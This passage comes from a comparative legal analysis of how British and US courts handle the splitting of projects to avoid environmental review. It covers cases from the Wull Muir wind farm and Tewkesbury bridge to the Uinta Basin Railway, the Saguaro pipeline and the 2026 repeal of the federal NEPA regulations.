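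*Raeshaw* concerned Wull Muir, an eight-turbine scheme in the Scottish Borders. The council refused permission, but a reporter, the official who decides planning appeals for the Scottish Ministers, granted it in January 2025. A neighbouring estate had objected that the EIA left out the grid connection. The reporter replied in one paragraph that any connection would "be subject to its own evaluation" if it needed planning permission, and that the allegation of salami slicing was misplaced because nobody had tried to avoid an EIA.

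The Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, quashed the permission on 17 February 2026. It held that intention is irrelevant to salami slicing, so the reporter had applied the wrong definition. He had also never examined whether the turbines and the cable were connected closely enough to form one project. Unlike the judge in the spaceport case, he did not know whether the later works would need planning permission, so he could not assume that anyone would assess them.

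The judges also criticised the way he had weighed the scheme. He had counted the clean electricity, which depends on the cable, in the scheme's favour, while leaving the cable's harm for later. Tewkesbury's planners had done much the same when they credited the bridge with the benefits of the new homes and told councillors to ignore the traffic. Andrews had called that irrational, because "you cannot have one without the other". A developer who claims the benefits of a second part has admitted that it is coming. Comparing the benefits in the developer's application with the harms in its EIA may be the most practical check in the British cases, because an official can do it without deciding where a project ends.

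The wind industry had substantial reasons for assessing the grid connection later. The developer's planning manager had worked on 28 British wind farms, and none of their EIAs had assessed the off-site connection in detail. A connection agreement can commit a developer to tens of millions of pounds, so many prefer to get permission for the turbines first. The objector's planning consultant replied that Wull Muir's connection point was already known and that the developer could have studied the cable by the time of the appeal. The Court of Session found that this evidence supported the view that an earlier assessment would have been realistic. A developer with no connection offer and no idea whether the cable would run above or below ground would have a better case for waiting.

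The Court of Session expressly left it to the Scottish Ministers to decide whether the wind farm and its cable were one project, and sent the appeal to a different reporter. *Gridlocked*, a commentary by the law firm Tughans, wrongly states at the start that the court decided they were one project, but correctly adds that the ruling does not require every wind farm application to include the grid connection. The new reporter could still treat the cable as separate, after properly considering the facts and explaining why.

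### How far judges defer to the authority

That outcome follows from British law, under which the planning authority decides what the project is and a court intervenes only if the decision is irrational or contains another legal error, such as a wrong definition. Irish judges have in effect decided for themselves whether wind farm developments are one project.

Deference to planning authorities can be defended because whether two developments are one project is a question of degree that depends on local facts. A planning officer is better placed than a judge reading the file months later to know whether a town has wanted a bypass for years or whether a road makes sense only with the houses. Strict rules could also delay useful works. In a 2023 case about the Sizewell C nuclear power station, the Court of Appeal approved a "staged approach", in which the authority assesses cumulative effects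 once it can do so meaningfully. The court also warned of "sclerosis in the planning system".

But as Lawrence says, such decisions are difficult to predict, even though they are easy to explain. The Court allowed the government to treat Sizewell's permanent water supply as a separate project, although a nuclear power station needs water as surely as a wind farm needs a cable. Judges also disagree with each other. The first judge in *Burridge* accepted that the two plants depended on each other but thought the distance made them separate developments, and the High Court had upheld Tewkesbury's decision to consider the bridge alone. Brodies, a Scottish law firm, takes the disagreement over Tewkesbury's decision as a sign of how much room there is for different conclusions.

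Lang's factors would be evenly split on the 90 hectares of farmland covered by the two applications. The halves have the same owner and a committee might well decide both applications on the same day, which favours treating them as one project, but each half could function and sell without the other. One council could reasonably find a single project and another could find two, and a court would probably uphold either decision.

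FTB Chambers' *Splitting hairs* (2026), an analysis by planning barristers, objects to this and contrasts *Raeshaw* with a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that an EIA for an oil well must cover the emissions from burning the oil. The majority in that case wanted an objective approach to a project's effects, so that different authorities would treat similar projects alike. An authority therefore has wide discretion to decide what the project is but much less to decide what counts as its effects, even though the first decision can determine most of the second.

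The case for deferring to an authority's judgment is weakest when the authority is also the developer. Tewkesbury council designed the bridge, negotiated the grant, decided that no EIA was necessary and gave itself permission. It knew the area very well, but it stood to lose £8.1 million if it decided otherwise. The Court of Appeal did not have to decide how much weight such a council's judgment deserves, because it found that the council had never considered whether the bridge was part of a larger project.

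The Irish rule is more predictable, so developers know from the start that the EIA must include the cable and can plan for it. It works because almost every wind farm depends on its cable in the same way, whereas the relationship between roads and housing varies much more. A rule that treated every new road and the homes beside it as one project would have covered the Tewkesbury bridge, but it would also have joined Grantham's bypass to a suburb that the town might never have built.

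## United States: a highway, a logging road and four pipeline upgrades

American courts decide most segmentation cases by asking whether one part of a project would be worth building without the rest, a test called independent utility. The test came from disputes over roads, where an agency cannot study or pay for a whole network at once and has to divide it somewhere. The leading rulings come from the federal courts of appeals, known as circuits, most of which cover several states. An agency that divides a project can often write a short environmental assessment instead of a full impact statement.

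### An expressway with a park in the middle

In the mid-1950s, officials in San Antonio suggested a highway from the city's airport to its centre. The route that Texas chose in 1963 would take six to eight lanes through the Brackenridge-Olmos parklands, which contained the zoo, two golf courses and an open-air theatre. Estimates of the parkland needed ranged from 116 to 250 acres. The road had considerable local support. In 1961 voters had voted 40,799 to 23,775 to borrow money to buy the land, although the ballot paper did not give the route.

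Under section 4(f) of a 1966 transport statute, the federal Secretary of Transportation could not approve a project that used public parkland if there was a "feasible and prudent alternative". In December 1969 the Secretary, John Volpe, said that he could not justify the middle section of the road, and offered to fund the two ends if Texas would study another route for the middle. Texas refused, and Volpe announced in an Earth Day speech that he had saved a park in San Antonio. In August 1970 Texas accepted the offer, and nine days later Volpe authorised construction of both ends, although nobody had written an impact statement for any part of the road.

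Local conservationists sued in 1967 but could not at first stop the work. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to take the case at that stage in *400 U.S. 968* (1970). In his dissent, Justice Hugo Black imagined mothers deserting the park for fear of interstate trucks. Contractors had built almost a third of the southern end by the time the Fifth Circuit, in *San Antonio Conservation Society v. Texas Highway Department* (1971), ordered construction to stop until the Secretary had reviewed the expressway as one project.

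The government argued that the two ends took no parkland. The Texas Observer (1971) reported that both did, but the judges thought this did not matter, because Section 4(f) applied to a "project" and gave the Secretary no power to approve one in segments. Texas had presented the expressway as a single project at its public hearing and in its request for federal money, and Volpe had treated it as one by making the money for the ends depend on a study of the middle. Building up to the park from both sides would make its destruction inevitable, or at least leave very few routes around the park. For the same reason, the court rejected the argument that NEPA did not apply to the ends.

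Volpe complained that the case against him depended on accusing him of bad faith. The court answered that nobody had accused him of it and that the conservationists did not need to. He had been looking for a compromise between people determined to build the road and people determined to keep the park, but the approval was still unlawful. In the railway case 33 years later, the European court also treated Spain's good faith as no defence.

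Texas then declared that it would build the highway "with 100% state money if necessary". Because NEPA covers only federal actions, this would have freed the road from review. The Fifth Circuit refused to let the state avoid review through "a mere change in bookkeeping", since Texas had asked for federal approval, received it and started building. Judge Clark dissented on this point. No federal money had yet changed hands, and he saw no ground for stopping the state from finishing the road if it gave up that money for good. His argument would be stronger if Texas had not admitted that it would spend the federal money on other roads.

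The conservationists' victory did not last. A court later ruled that Congress had ended federal involvement in the park section through a 1973 highway act, exempting it from both statutes, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *San Antonio Conservation Soc'y v. Texas Highway Dep't* (1974). Texas then built the road through the park.

Everyone had always called the road the North Expressway, so the 1971 judges never had to decide what makes several roads one project. The court would have needed a test for that if Texas had given the three sections different names and separate hearings from the start.

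### Choosing where a road ends

In 1973 another court of appeals, the Eighth Circuit, decided that an impact statement could cover a single highway segment if that segment had "independent utility". Iowa had a 20-year plan for nearly 2,000 miles of highway and had applied for federal money for seven of them. According to Hapke (1985), in *Thomas v. Peterson*, the opponents wanted a statement on the entire plan, and the trial judge ordered one on 14 miles. The Eighth Circuit thought that a statement on 2,000 tentative miles would be expensive and give the public little information, but that a statement on a short piece would miss the cumulative effects and could rule out other routes before anyone had considered them. The 14 miles lacked independent utility, so the court sent the case back to the trial judge.

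The federal highway rule now has three conditions. The text in the eCFR's *Environmental Impact and Related Procedures* (2025), the government's online code of regulations, applies to highway, rail and public transport projects at every level of review, including categorical exclusions. The project under review must:

- connect "logical termini", meaning rational end points, and be long enough to address environmental matters on a broad scope
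- have independent utility, so that it is usable and a reasonable expenditure even if nobody makes any other transport improvements in the area
- not restrict the consideration of alternatives for other reasonably foreseeable transport improvements.

A rational end point is a place where traffic has a reason to start or stop, such as a town or a junction with another main road. The second condition would be very weak if it required only that a road be usable, because almost any stretch of road is. It also requires that the road be a "reasonable expenditure", and agencies usually leave records of how they justified their spending. The third condition covers a road that is well worth building but would force the next section through, for example, a marsh.

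The U.S. Department of Transportation reissued this rule in July 2025. The final version, *National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (2026), is dated 1 September 2026 and makes what the department calls minor technical changes, without changing the substance. The department says it may propose further changes to speed up reviews. For now this is probably the clearest American rule on segmentation still in force, but it does not cover forests or pipelines.

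### Proposals and plans

In *Kleppe v Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court limited the duty to assess projects together. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted the Interior Department to write one statement on coal development across the Northern Great Plains. The department was preparing a national statement on coal leasing and separate statements for individual developments, but it said it had no plan for the region. The Court held that NEPA requires a statement only when an agency makes a proposal, and that officials had at most contemplated a regional programme. It rejected the lower court's approach of weighing factors such as how likely the programme was and how many resources the government was already committing.

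The Court also said that an agency must consider proposals together when they are pending at the same time and will have cumulative effects on a region. A developer who filed both halves of a project on the same day would fall under this duty but could escape the current European wording on cumulation. If the developer instead waited for the first permit before filing the second half, the European wording would apply but this duty would not.

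Hapke, a lawyer at the US Department of Agriculture writing in a personal capacity, thought the line between proposed and contemplated actions was artificial. It encourages agencies to keep their plans informal or to define each proposal narrowly, and the Court gave no test for where to draw it. But without a line, an agency would have to study every idea its staff put on paper, including many that it will drop.

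### The 1978 rules

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality turned the case law into regulations that bound every federal agency. The Council withdrew the regulations in April 2025 and made the repeal final in January 2026, but they still matter because the courts used them in the logging road and pipeline cases.

The federal regulation 40 CFR 1508.25 listed the kinds of action that belonged in the same impact statement. It set out three ways for actions to be connected and two further categories for actions that were not.

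| Category | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Connected, by trigger | One action automatically triggers another that may need its own statement | A dam that will flood a main road, which the agency must then move |
| Connected, by precondition | One action cannot or will not proceed unless the other happens before it or at the same time | A mine that needs a new power line |
| Connected, as interdependent parts | The actions are parts of a larger action and depend on it for their justification | Two halves of a canal |
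| Cumulative | Proposed actions together have significant effects | Two unrelated mines draining into one river |
| Similar | Common features, such as timing or place, make it useful to study the actions together | Several grazing permits in one valley in the same year |

The category of cumulative actions covered much more than split projects, since it could put unrelated developers' projects into one statement. It could also include projects with independent utility. Each half of the 90-hectare housing estate would sell without the other, so under the independent utility test an agency could review them separately. But if the estate needed some federal approval, both applications were pending and the halves' joint effects were significant, the 1978 rules called for a single statement.

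Under a separate definition of significance, an agency could not avoid significance by calling an action temporary or "by breaking it down into small component parts". This was the closest the national regulations came to prohibiting splitting, and it did not mention motive.

Judges were slow to apply the 1978 regulations. Hapke describes a 1983 case in which a federal court in New Jersey upheld a finding of no significant impact for the first half of a wetlands development. The project had been split in two on purpose to avoid a full environmental impact statement, and the court ignored the regulations. He calls *Thomas v. Peterson*, decided in February 1985, the first appeals court ruling to interpret the provisions on connected actions and cumulative effects.

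### A road for timber

The Jersey Jack area of Idaho's Nezperce National Forest lies beside the Salmon River, between two wildernesses. Congress left it out of both, so the Forest Service could develop it. The area had no roads, and in 1980 the agency proposed a gravel road to reach timber that it planned to sell. It wrote a short environmental assessment of the road alone, concluded that the effects would not be significant and approved the road in February 1981. It then assessed and approved one timber sale that November and another the following June, each time finding no significant impact. None of the assessments considered the road and the sales together.

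In the impact statement for its 1974 plan for the whole forest, the Forest Service left local effects for later and promised a further statement for each area. It wrote ten of these but none for Jersey Jack. This left a general study of the forest and a set of small studies of single actions, but no study that added up the effects of logging one valley.

Landowners, ranchers, hunters and conservation groups sued. The trial judge thought a joint statement "would require needless speculation" about the sales. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision and required one statement for the road and the timber sales it was meant to serve. The court also halted construction until the agency had studied the risk to the endangered Rocky Mountain gray wolf.

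The loggers needed the road to get the timber out, and the court found that nobody would have built it except to serve the planned sales. Most of the judges' evidence came from the Forest Service's own papers. In its assessment, the agency gave timber access as the reason for the road, and in its cost-benefit analysis it counted timber as the only significant benefit. *Thomas v. Peterson*, a case summary by AASHTO, the association of state highway officials, quotes a letter in which the regional forester wrote that sales in the near future would depend on early completion of parts of the road.

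The Forest Service replied that the sales were too uncertain and too distant to study. The court answered that sales certain enough to justify building the road were certain enough for the agency to analyse their effects. The English Court of Appeal used almost the same reasoning in 2023 about Tewkesbury's railway bridge.

The court also explained why studying the sales only after building the road would be too late. Once the agency had paid for the road, it could recover most of the cost only by selling timber, so it would favour sales that it might have rejected if it had considered the road and the sales together at the start. In San Antonio, similar pressure on the park came from the highway's layout rather than its cost.

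The ruling is hard to fault on its facts, but it relied heavily on the agency's candid written statements. If the agency had also listed firefighting, hunting access and recreation among the road's benefits, it would have been much harder to show that the road lacked independent utility.

### Four upgrades of one pipeline

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate gas pipelines, faced this problem with the 300 Line, a pipeline that carries gas from western Pennsylvania to New Jersey. The eastern part dated from the 1950s and was almost entirely 24-inch pipe. Between 2010 and 2013 the pipeline's owner, Tennessee Gas, laid 30-inch pipe alongside all of it, under four separate approvals.

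| Project | Key dates | New pipe |
|---|---|---|
| 300 Line Project | Approved May 2010, finished November 2011 | about 130 miles in eight sections |
| Northeast Supply Diversification | Application November 2010 | 6.8 miles |
| Northeast Upgrade | Application March 2011, approved May 2012 | 40 miles in five sections |
| MPP Project | Application December 2011 | 7.9 miles |

The first project left seven gaps, and the other three filled them. FERC assessed the Northeast Upgrade without considering the other three and found no significant impact. The environmental group Delaware Riverkeeper Network and its allies said that this upgrade alone cleared 265 acres of forest, and that the four projects together permanently deforested 628 acres. They had objected to segmentation since November 2010, before Tennessee Gas filed the application.

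In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that FERC had broken the law. The four projects were connected actions under the 1978 regulation, which FERC had not cited in its defence. FERC relied instead on factors, similar to the highway rule, from a 1987 case about a subway, and the court found that it failed on those too. That finding does not depend on the regulation, so it should survive the repeal.

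FERC argued only that no end point was more logical than another. The judges replied that this reasoning would let FERC approve a pipeline one foot at a time. To show independent utility, FERC pointed out that each upgrade had its own contracts with gas shippers. But FERC's own policy required a company to show that it could pay for new capacity without help from existing customers, so even a very short upgrade would come with contracts, and having them did not show that the third upgrade made sense without the first.

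Tennessee Gas's figures suggested the opposite. The first project added 350,000 dekatherms of daily capacity with about 130 miles of pipe. (A dekatherm is roughly 1,000 cubic feet of gas.) The Northeast Upgrade added 636,000 dekatherms with 40 miles. It added about six times as much capacity per mile because it completed a system that the first project had mostly built. The company had told FERC this when it asked to combine the two projects' costs in its prices.

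Tennessee Gas said that it had not known in 2010 that it would end up replacing the whole line. The court accepted that this might be true but thought it irrelevant, because FERC could see the overall scheme by the time it reviewed the third application. This seems fair to both sides, because the company did not have to predict its later projects when it first applied, and FERC had to consider them once it had received the applications.

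All three judges agreed that FERC had also failed to analyse the projects' cumulative effects. FERC had said only that it did not expect the other pipelines to contribute significantly, much as Bulgaria's officials had done with the wind farms at Kaliakra. Judge Brown would have decided the case on this ground alone. Several of the projects were already complete, so she thought the finding of segmentation could achieve nothing in practice beyond a better study of cumulative effects. By the time the court sent the case back to FERC for further analysis, the company had felled the trees and laid the pipe.

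### Applying independent utility to the three cases

The three highway conditions can be applied to all three disputes, although only the judges in the pipeline case considered end points and independent utility in turn. The Fifth Circuit ruled before the test existed. The Ninth Circuit relied mainly on the 1978 regulation, then added that the road had too little utility of its own.

| | San Antonio expressway | Jersey Jack road | Northeast Upgrade |
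|---|---|---|---|
| Part approved | The two ends | The road without the sales | The third of four upgrades |
| Logical end points? | No, both ends stopped at the park | Only if the timber counts as a destination | No, FERC did not claim any |
| Worth building alone? | Doubtful, though local traffic might have used the ends | No | It had a use, but one that depended on the other upgrades |
| Did it restrict alternatives? | Yes, it left few routes that avoided the park | Yes, it put pressure on the agency to sell timber | Not much, since the old pipe already fixed the route |

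The expressway shows why the highway rule needs more than independent utility. Texas could have argued that a road from the city centre to the edge of the park would relieve some streets, and a sympathetic judge might have agreed. It would have been much harder to argue that building the two ends of the expressway left the choice of route between them open, as the rule's third condition requires. That condition would have revealed very little about the pipeline, where the lack of end points was better evidence of splitting.

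### Does every part have some use of its own?

Critics of the independent utility test object that almost any part of a project has some use. In the 1970s, for example, the Army Corps of Engineers planned to replace and enlarge one of a series of old locks on the Mississippi. Barges would benefit from one modern lock, so it had utility by itself, but the full benefit would come only if the Corps enlarged all the others. The court asked instead whether the first lock would commit the government to the rest, which favoured a study of the whole series. Hapke thought that judges of the period often chose the test that gave the result they wanted, discussing the commitment of resources when they wanted a broad environmental impact statement and independent utility when they wanted to uphold a narrow one.

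The Ninth Circuit answered this objection by asking whether building the first phase alone would be "irrational, or at least unwise", rather than whether that phase was of any use. It had used this standard in 1974 to approve a separate statement for an Idaho dam that was worth building whether or not its second phase followed. The D.C. Circuit rejected any reading of the test that would let hundred-yard lengths of pipe pass. Both courts also looked at the finances, which agencies and companies tend to treat more carefully than their environmental papers.

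The independent utility test can also be read too strictly. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit allowed a separate review of a plan to widen about 16 miles of Interstate 270 outside Washington. The judges observed that every road in a network makes the others more useful, so if mutual benefit were enough to join projects together, no road would ever have independent utility. In 2014 the court distinguished the 300 Line from the highway on physical grounds. Drivers can leave Interstate 270 at any junction, but that part of the pipeline had no branches. All the gas that entered at one end passed through every new section before it came out, so no customer took gas from the Northeast Upgrade in particular.

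The D.C. Circuit also emphasised timing, which was why one judge, Silberman, joined the majority opinion. The court said that if the first upgrade had been in service for ten years before the third application, the gap would have suggested that each was worth having by itself. It did not say how it would treat a gap of three or five years. A company could in theory wait, as landowners could under Ireland's three-year forestry rule, but this would be expensive for a business that wants to sell the extra capacity. Filing the applications a few months apart might help an English developer, but it did not help Tennessee Gas, because construction and reviews still overlapped.

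Later judges have read the case narrowly. The D.C. Circuit's *Alabama Municipal Distributors Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2024) concerned the Evangeline Pass project, new pipes and compressors in the south-eastern United States that would send gas to an export terminal. The Sierra Club argued that FERC should have reviewed it together with four other projects: the terminal, an increase in its capacity, the pipeline that served as its hub, and two more supply lines. The court asked how far the projects depended on each other physically and functionally, and whether they overlapped in time.

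The court found enough evidence for FERC's view that the projects were separate. The terminal could get its gas in many ways, the two other supply lines did not carry gas from Evangeline Pass, and none of the projects shared an owner with Evangeline Pass. FERC had approved the terminal and the hub in 2019, before anyone applied for Evangeline Pass. The two supply lines overlapped with it in time, but the court held that this alone does not connect projects.

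The comparison works for the two supply lines, but less well for the terminal. The judges considered whether the terminal needed Evangeline Pass, which it did not, but not whether anyone would have built Evangeline Pass without the terminal. The Ninth Circuit had taken that second approach to the logging road. A supply line to an export terminal seems to have little purpose without the terminal. Reviewing the two projects together might have changed little, since the terminal had approval before the supply line was proposed, but the result of an independence test can depend on which project the court starts with.

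### Two exclusions for one project

An agency can also acknowledge that it has a single project but divide it when applying the exemptions from review. In *Friends of the Inyo v Forest Service* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a plan to drill for gold in California's Inyo National Forest and then restore the site. The Forest Service had one categorical exclusion for mineral exploration lasting up to a year and another for improving wildlife habitat. The drilling fitted the first, but the restoration would take longer than a year, so the agency combined the two exclusions and wrote neither an environmental assessment nor an impact statement.

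The court held that the Forest Service could not combine two exclusions when neither covered the whole project. The agency had found in advance that short exploration and habitat work each normally do little harm, but had made no such finding about projects that combine the two. If agencies could combine exclusions freely, they could assemble a large project from small exempt pieces without considering its total effect.

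The agency's position had some logic, because restoration repairs some of the damage from drilling, and it seems odd that a company should face more review for promising to clean up. But the problem is fairly easy to fix. The Forest Service can write an environmental assessment, or it can create a single exclusion for exploration followed by restoration if it shows that such projects, taken as a whole, normally have no significant effects.

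## United States: the Uinta Basin Railway and the Saguaro pipeline

The rulings on the logging road and the pipeline upgrades required agencies to study projects together when one made little sense without the other. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on far more of these decisions. By early 2026 the White House had withdrawn the government-wide rules on connected actions, and departments were writing their own.

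### A railway for oil

The Uinta Basin in north-eastern Utah is about the size of Maryland and contains large reserves of waxy crude oil. The oil is thick at ordinary temperatures, so producers take it out in heated tanker trucks over narrow mountain roads. In 2020 seven Utah counties asked the federal Surface Transportation Board to approve an 88-mile railway from the basin to the national network, so that trains could carry the oil to refineries on the Gulf Coast.

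The Board wrote an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, including appendices, which studied the railway's effects on wetlands, wildlife and air quality. It also forecast how many wells might follow, and estimated that the extra oil could cause emissions equal to 0.04% to 0.1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The upper figure is about what Sweden emits. But the Board did not fully analyse the effects of the wells and refineries, because it had no control over them and other authorities would have to approve any new drilling. It approved the railway in December 2021. One member, Oberman, dissented, arguing that the line's "entire purpose" was to stimulate oil production.

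A Colorado county on the oil trains' route and several environmental groups sued. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit struck down the approval, partly because it considered more drilling and refining to be reasonably foreseeable results of the railway. All eight participating Supreme Court justices voted to reverse that decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, and Kavanaugh (2025) wrote the opinion for five of them.

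NEPA calls for a statement on the "proposed action", which Kavanaugh took to mean the project at hand. The railway's own effects count even if they appear later or far away, such as run-off that harms fish many miles downstream. An oil well is a separate project that breaks the chain of causation, so its effects do not count. In his view it makes no difference that the wells are foreseeable, or that nobody would drill them without the railway. He gave the example of a highway agency, which need not study the houses that a new highway might one day lead somebody to build nearby.

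He also relied on an earlier ruling that an agency does not legally cause an effect it has no power to prevent. The Board licenses railways, while other bodies regulate wells and refineries.

The judgment also requires courts to accept an agency's choice of what its environmental review covers, provided that the choice falls within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Even if an environmental impact statement is too narrow, a court need not annul the approval unless there is reason to think that the agency might have refused the project after a fuller study. This could weaken challenges to splitting as much as the ruling on separate projects does, because objectors could prove that an agency wrongly left out half a project and still fail to stop the first half from being built.

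The railway differed from a typical case of splitting because the counties applied for the whole line at once and the Board wrote a full statement. The dispute was about how much that statement should cover. English judges have also been more lenient in disputes over coverage than in cases where a developer avoids an EIA altogether. But the reasoning in the railway case applies beyond such disputes, since an agency that wants to write only a short assessment can also describe the rest of a development as a separate project.

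### The ski resort

The Court left room for some projects to be studied together. Kavanaugh accepted that projects may be interrelated and close in time and place, such as a ski resort and homes built beside it at the same time. An agency must then ask whether they are "a single project within the authority of the agency in question". He conceded that there may be a grey area, and told judges to defer to any reasonable line the agency draws within it.

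He gave no test for deciding what counts as a single project. The opinion does not discuss independent utility or the appeals court rulings that developed it. Those rulings therefore probably survive where one agency controls all the parts. The Forest Service controlled both the logging road and the timber sales, and FERC had to approve all four pipeline upgrades. But an agency with a plausible reason for treating the parts separately now has a better chance of winning.

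In a Harvard analysis, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, Kranz and Perls (2025) read the ruling as excusing agencies from studying projects that are separate in time or space, or outside their control. On this reading, any one of these conditions is enough. An agency reviewing a ski resort could apparently leave out neighboring homes built around the same time if a different authority approves them.

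Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the majority had relied unnecessarily on policy. She would have decided the case solely on the limits of the Board's powers. She relied mainly on a case about Mexican trucks that the President had decided to admit to the United States. The agency that wrote the application rules did not have to study the trucks' pollution because it could not keep them out. Similarly, the Board could neither reject the line because of the oil nor forbid it to carry oil, since the Board's statute favours approving new lines and a railway must carry any cargo on reasonable request. The environmental groups had conceded that the Board understood its powers correctly.

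The two opinions would diverge if an agency could refuse a project because of the effects of later projects. Sotomayor wrote that an agency's duty to study effects grows with its authority to prevent them, although it may still set aside very remote ones. Under the majority's approach, an agency can leave out a later project's effects just because that project is separate. Sotomayor's test seems better for splitting, because statutes usually define an agency's powers but none defines when two projects are separate. Her test does not settle what happens when an agency has the power to refuse a project and chooses not to use it.

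### A thousand feet of pipeline

That situation arose within three months. The Saguaro pipeline would carry gas from the Waha Hub, a trading point in the West Texas gas fields, to the Rio Grande, where it would join a Mexican pipeline leading to an export terminal on the country's Pacific side. The American part is about 157 miles long according to the objectors and 155 according to FERC. FERC approved only the last 1,000 feet, at the border, after a short environmental assessment that found minimal effects. It did not review the rest of the line or the effects of building it.

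The border section is useless on its own and would fail any independent utility test. The D.C. Circuit warned in 2014 against letting FERC approve a pipeline one foot at a time, but in August 2025 it upheld FERC's approval of the section in *Sierra Club and Public Citizen v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (Walker, 2025). Most of the judgment is about jurisdiction under the gas laws, and the environmental ruling is much shorter.

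On jurisdiction, Walker held that FERC could have regulated the whole line because it would carry gas for export. FERC had at times denied having this power, which he said was wrong. But he held that FERC could choose whether to use the power, and that its reason for not using it, respect for the state regulator, was sensible. The Texas regulator, the Railroad Commission, has overseen pipelines for more than a century. FERC had also been consistent, citing nine earlier decisions in which it regulated only between 703 and 1,400 feet of pipe at the border.

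Under this practice, FERC once took jurisdiction over the whole of a border pipeline because it was only two miles long. Oddly, a short pipeline can therefore get complete federal oversight, while one of more than 150 miles gets oversight for less than a fifth of a mile.

The objectors had argued that the long line's environmental effects were indirect effects of the border section, but they expressly dropped this argument in a letter to the court eleven days after the Supreme Court's ruling. Walker rejected it anyway, writing that the long line was not part of a single project within FERC's authority because FERC had reasonably declined jurisdiction over it. The court did not need to decide the abandoned point, so this passage is weaker authority than the ruling on jurisdiction. If later judges follow it, however, an agency with optional powers could reduce its environmental duties by declining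 to use those powers.

The objectors also made an argument closer to an accusation of deliberate evasion. A pipeline that carries gas across state lines falls under a different federal power, with a federal environmental review. The objectors claimed that the company was calling the line a Texas pipeline only until it was built, and would then switch to interstate gas. As evidence, they noted that the line could carry 2.8 billion cubic feet a day, while the Texas pipeline it would connect to could supply only about 0.8 billion. The company replied that eight other Texas sources could supply up to 5 billion. It had certified that it would carry only Texas gas at first, but had also said that it might carry interstate gas later. The pipeline companies said this sequence was common.

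Walker thought the company was entitled to keep its options open and that FERC did not have to predict the future. If the line later turned out to be a ruse, FERC could revisit the matter, though he expressed no opinion about what it could then do. This is fair to a company that does not yet know who its customers will be, but it is a weak remedy for splitting, because by the time FERC revisited the matter the pipeline would be built and a study could no longer change the route.

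The objectors also complained that FERC had counted benefits beyond the border while ignoring harm on the Texas side. British judges have treated that kind of mismatch as evidence that two works are parts of a single project. But Walker found that FERC had mentioned the benefits only in reply to a Sierra Club comment, so the case does not really test that approach.

In September 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld another FERC approval, for the Cumberland pipeline in Tennessee. The builder was again Tennessee Gas, the owner of the 300 Line, and the pipeline was to supply a new gas-fired power plant of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity company. Although the pipeline depends closely on the plant, FERC approves pipelines and the Authority decides which plants it builds, so the two fall outside the Supreme Court's description of a single project within one agency's authority.

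| Project under review | Part left out | Could the agency regulate that part? | Must the agency study both after 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho logging road | Timber sales | Yes | Probably |
| Third 300 Line upgrade | Three other upgrades | Yes | Probably |
| Uinta Basin Railway | Oil wells and refineries | No | No |
| Saguaro border section | The line across Texas | Yes, but it declined | No |
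| Cumberland pipeline | Power plant | No | Probably not |

The table suggests that an agency's authority over both parts now matters more than whether one part is useful without the other. The logging road, the border section and the Cumberland pipeline are all almost useless alone, but only the road has a strong claim to a joint review. Under European law, by contrast, the lack of a single authority for both halves of the power line between Italy and Austria was no reason to treat them as two projects. Saguaro and Cumberland are poor evidence of how often agencies in general now win, because both were wins for FERC in one court, and FERC's habit of stopping near the border is unusual.

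### What replaced the common rules

The Council on Environmental Quality's repeal of its regulations became final on 8 January 2026. President Carter had ordered the Council in 1977 to issue binding rules, and President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains that the Council repealed the regulations because it concluded that, without the order, it had no power to bind other agencies. The Council received about 108,000 comments, most of them form letters, and did not change the repeal in response.

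In 1989 the Council's chairman had already asked Congress to put the Council's power to make rules into a statute, warning that rules based on an executive order were always open to challenge. The Council said it was not reconsidering the substance of its past rules, so the repeal was not a finding that the old provisions on connected actions or splitting had worked badly.

Agencies have guidance instead of binding rules. In *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, a memorandum of 29 September, the Council's chairman, Scarlett (2025), told them that NEPA does not require them to analyse the effects of another project if it meets any one of four conditions: it is separate in time, it is separate in place, it is outside their authority, or a third party would have to start it. The memorandum does not mention the ski resort or the possibility that neighbouring works form a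 single project. An agency may still study other projects if this helps it to decide, but it then has to explain where it set the limits of its analysis.

The memorandum came with a model text, the Council on Environmental Quality's *Agency NEPA Procedures Template*, which agencies may adapt or ignore. It differs from the 1978 rules as follows:

| Subject | 1978 rules | 2025 template |
|---|---|---|
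| Connected actions | Linked by trigger, precondition or interdependence | The same three links, but the other must be "a separate Federal action within the authority of" the same agency |
| Linked actions of other federal agencies | No separate category | "Related actions"; the agencies choose a lead agency, which decides the scope of the project |
| Cumulative actions | Proposals with significant joint effects belonged in one statement | No such category |
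| Cumulative effects | Included other people's projects | No definition; "effects" excludes those that "would need to be initiated by a third party" |
| Splitting | An agency could not avoid significance by dividing an action into small parts | No equivalent |

Under the template, the logging road and the timber sales would still be connected actions, since one agency controlled both. The restriction to federal actions is not entirely new, because the D.C. Circuit had already read the old rule that way. The greater loss of protection comes from dropping the category of cumulative actions. Two mines draining into the same river would no longer have to be assessed together merely because of their joint pollution. If different companies proposed them, the template's definition of effects would allow the agency to assess each mine without considering the other.

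The template also suggests that agencies set a dollar threshold above which they will generally treat an action as "major", one of the conditions for NEPA to apply. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Draft Template NEPA Rules Analysis* (2025) called the underlying reading of the statute novel. The draft it examined would have presumed that anything below the threshold was not major. Like a threshold in hectares, a dollar threshold gives applicants a reason to divide their projects. The template describes the threshold as non-binding, so an official could still object, but it includes no aggregation rule.

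The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), in force since 24 February, moved most of the department's procedures into a handbook, which the department can change more quickly than a regulation. The handbook's guidance on other projects closely follows the memorandum. A bureau "may, but is not required to by NEPA," analyse the effects of projects that are separate in time or place, lie outside its authority or depend on a third party.

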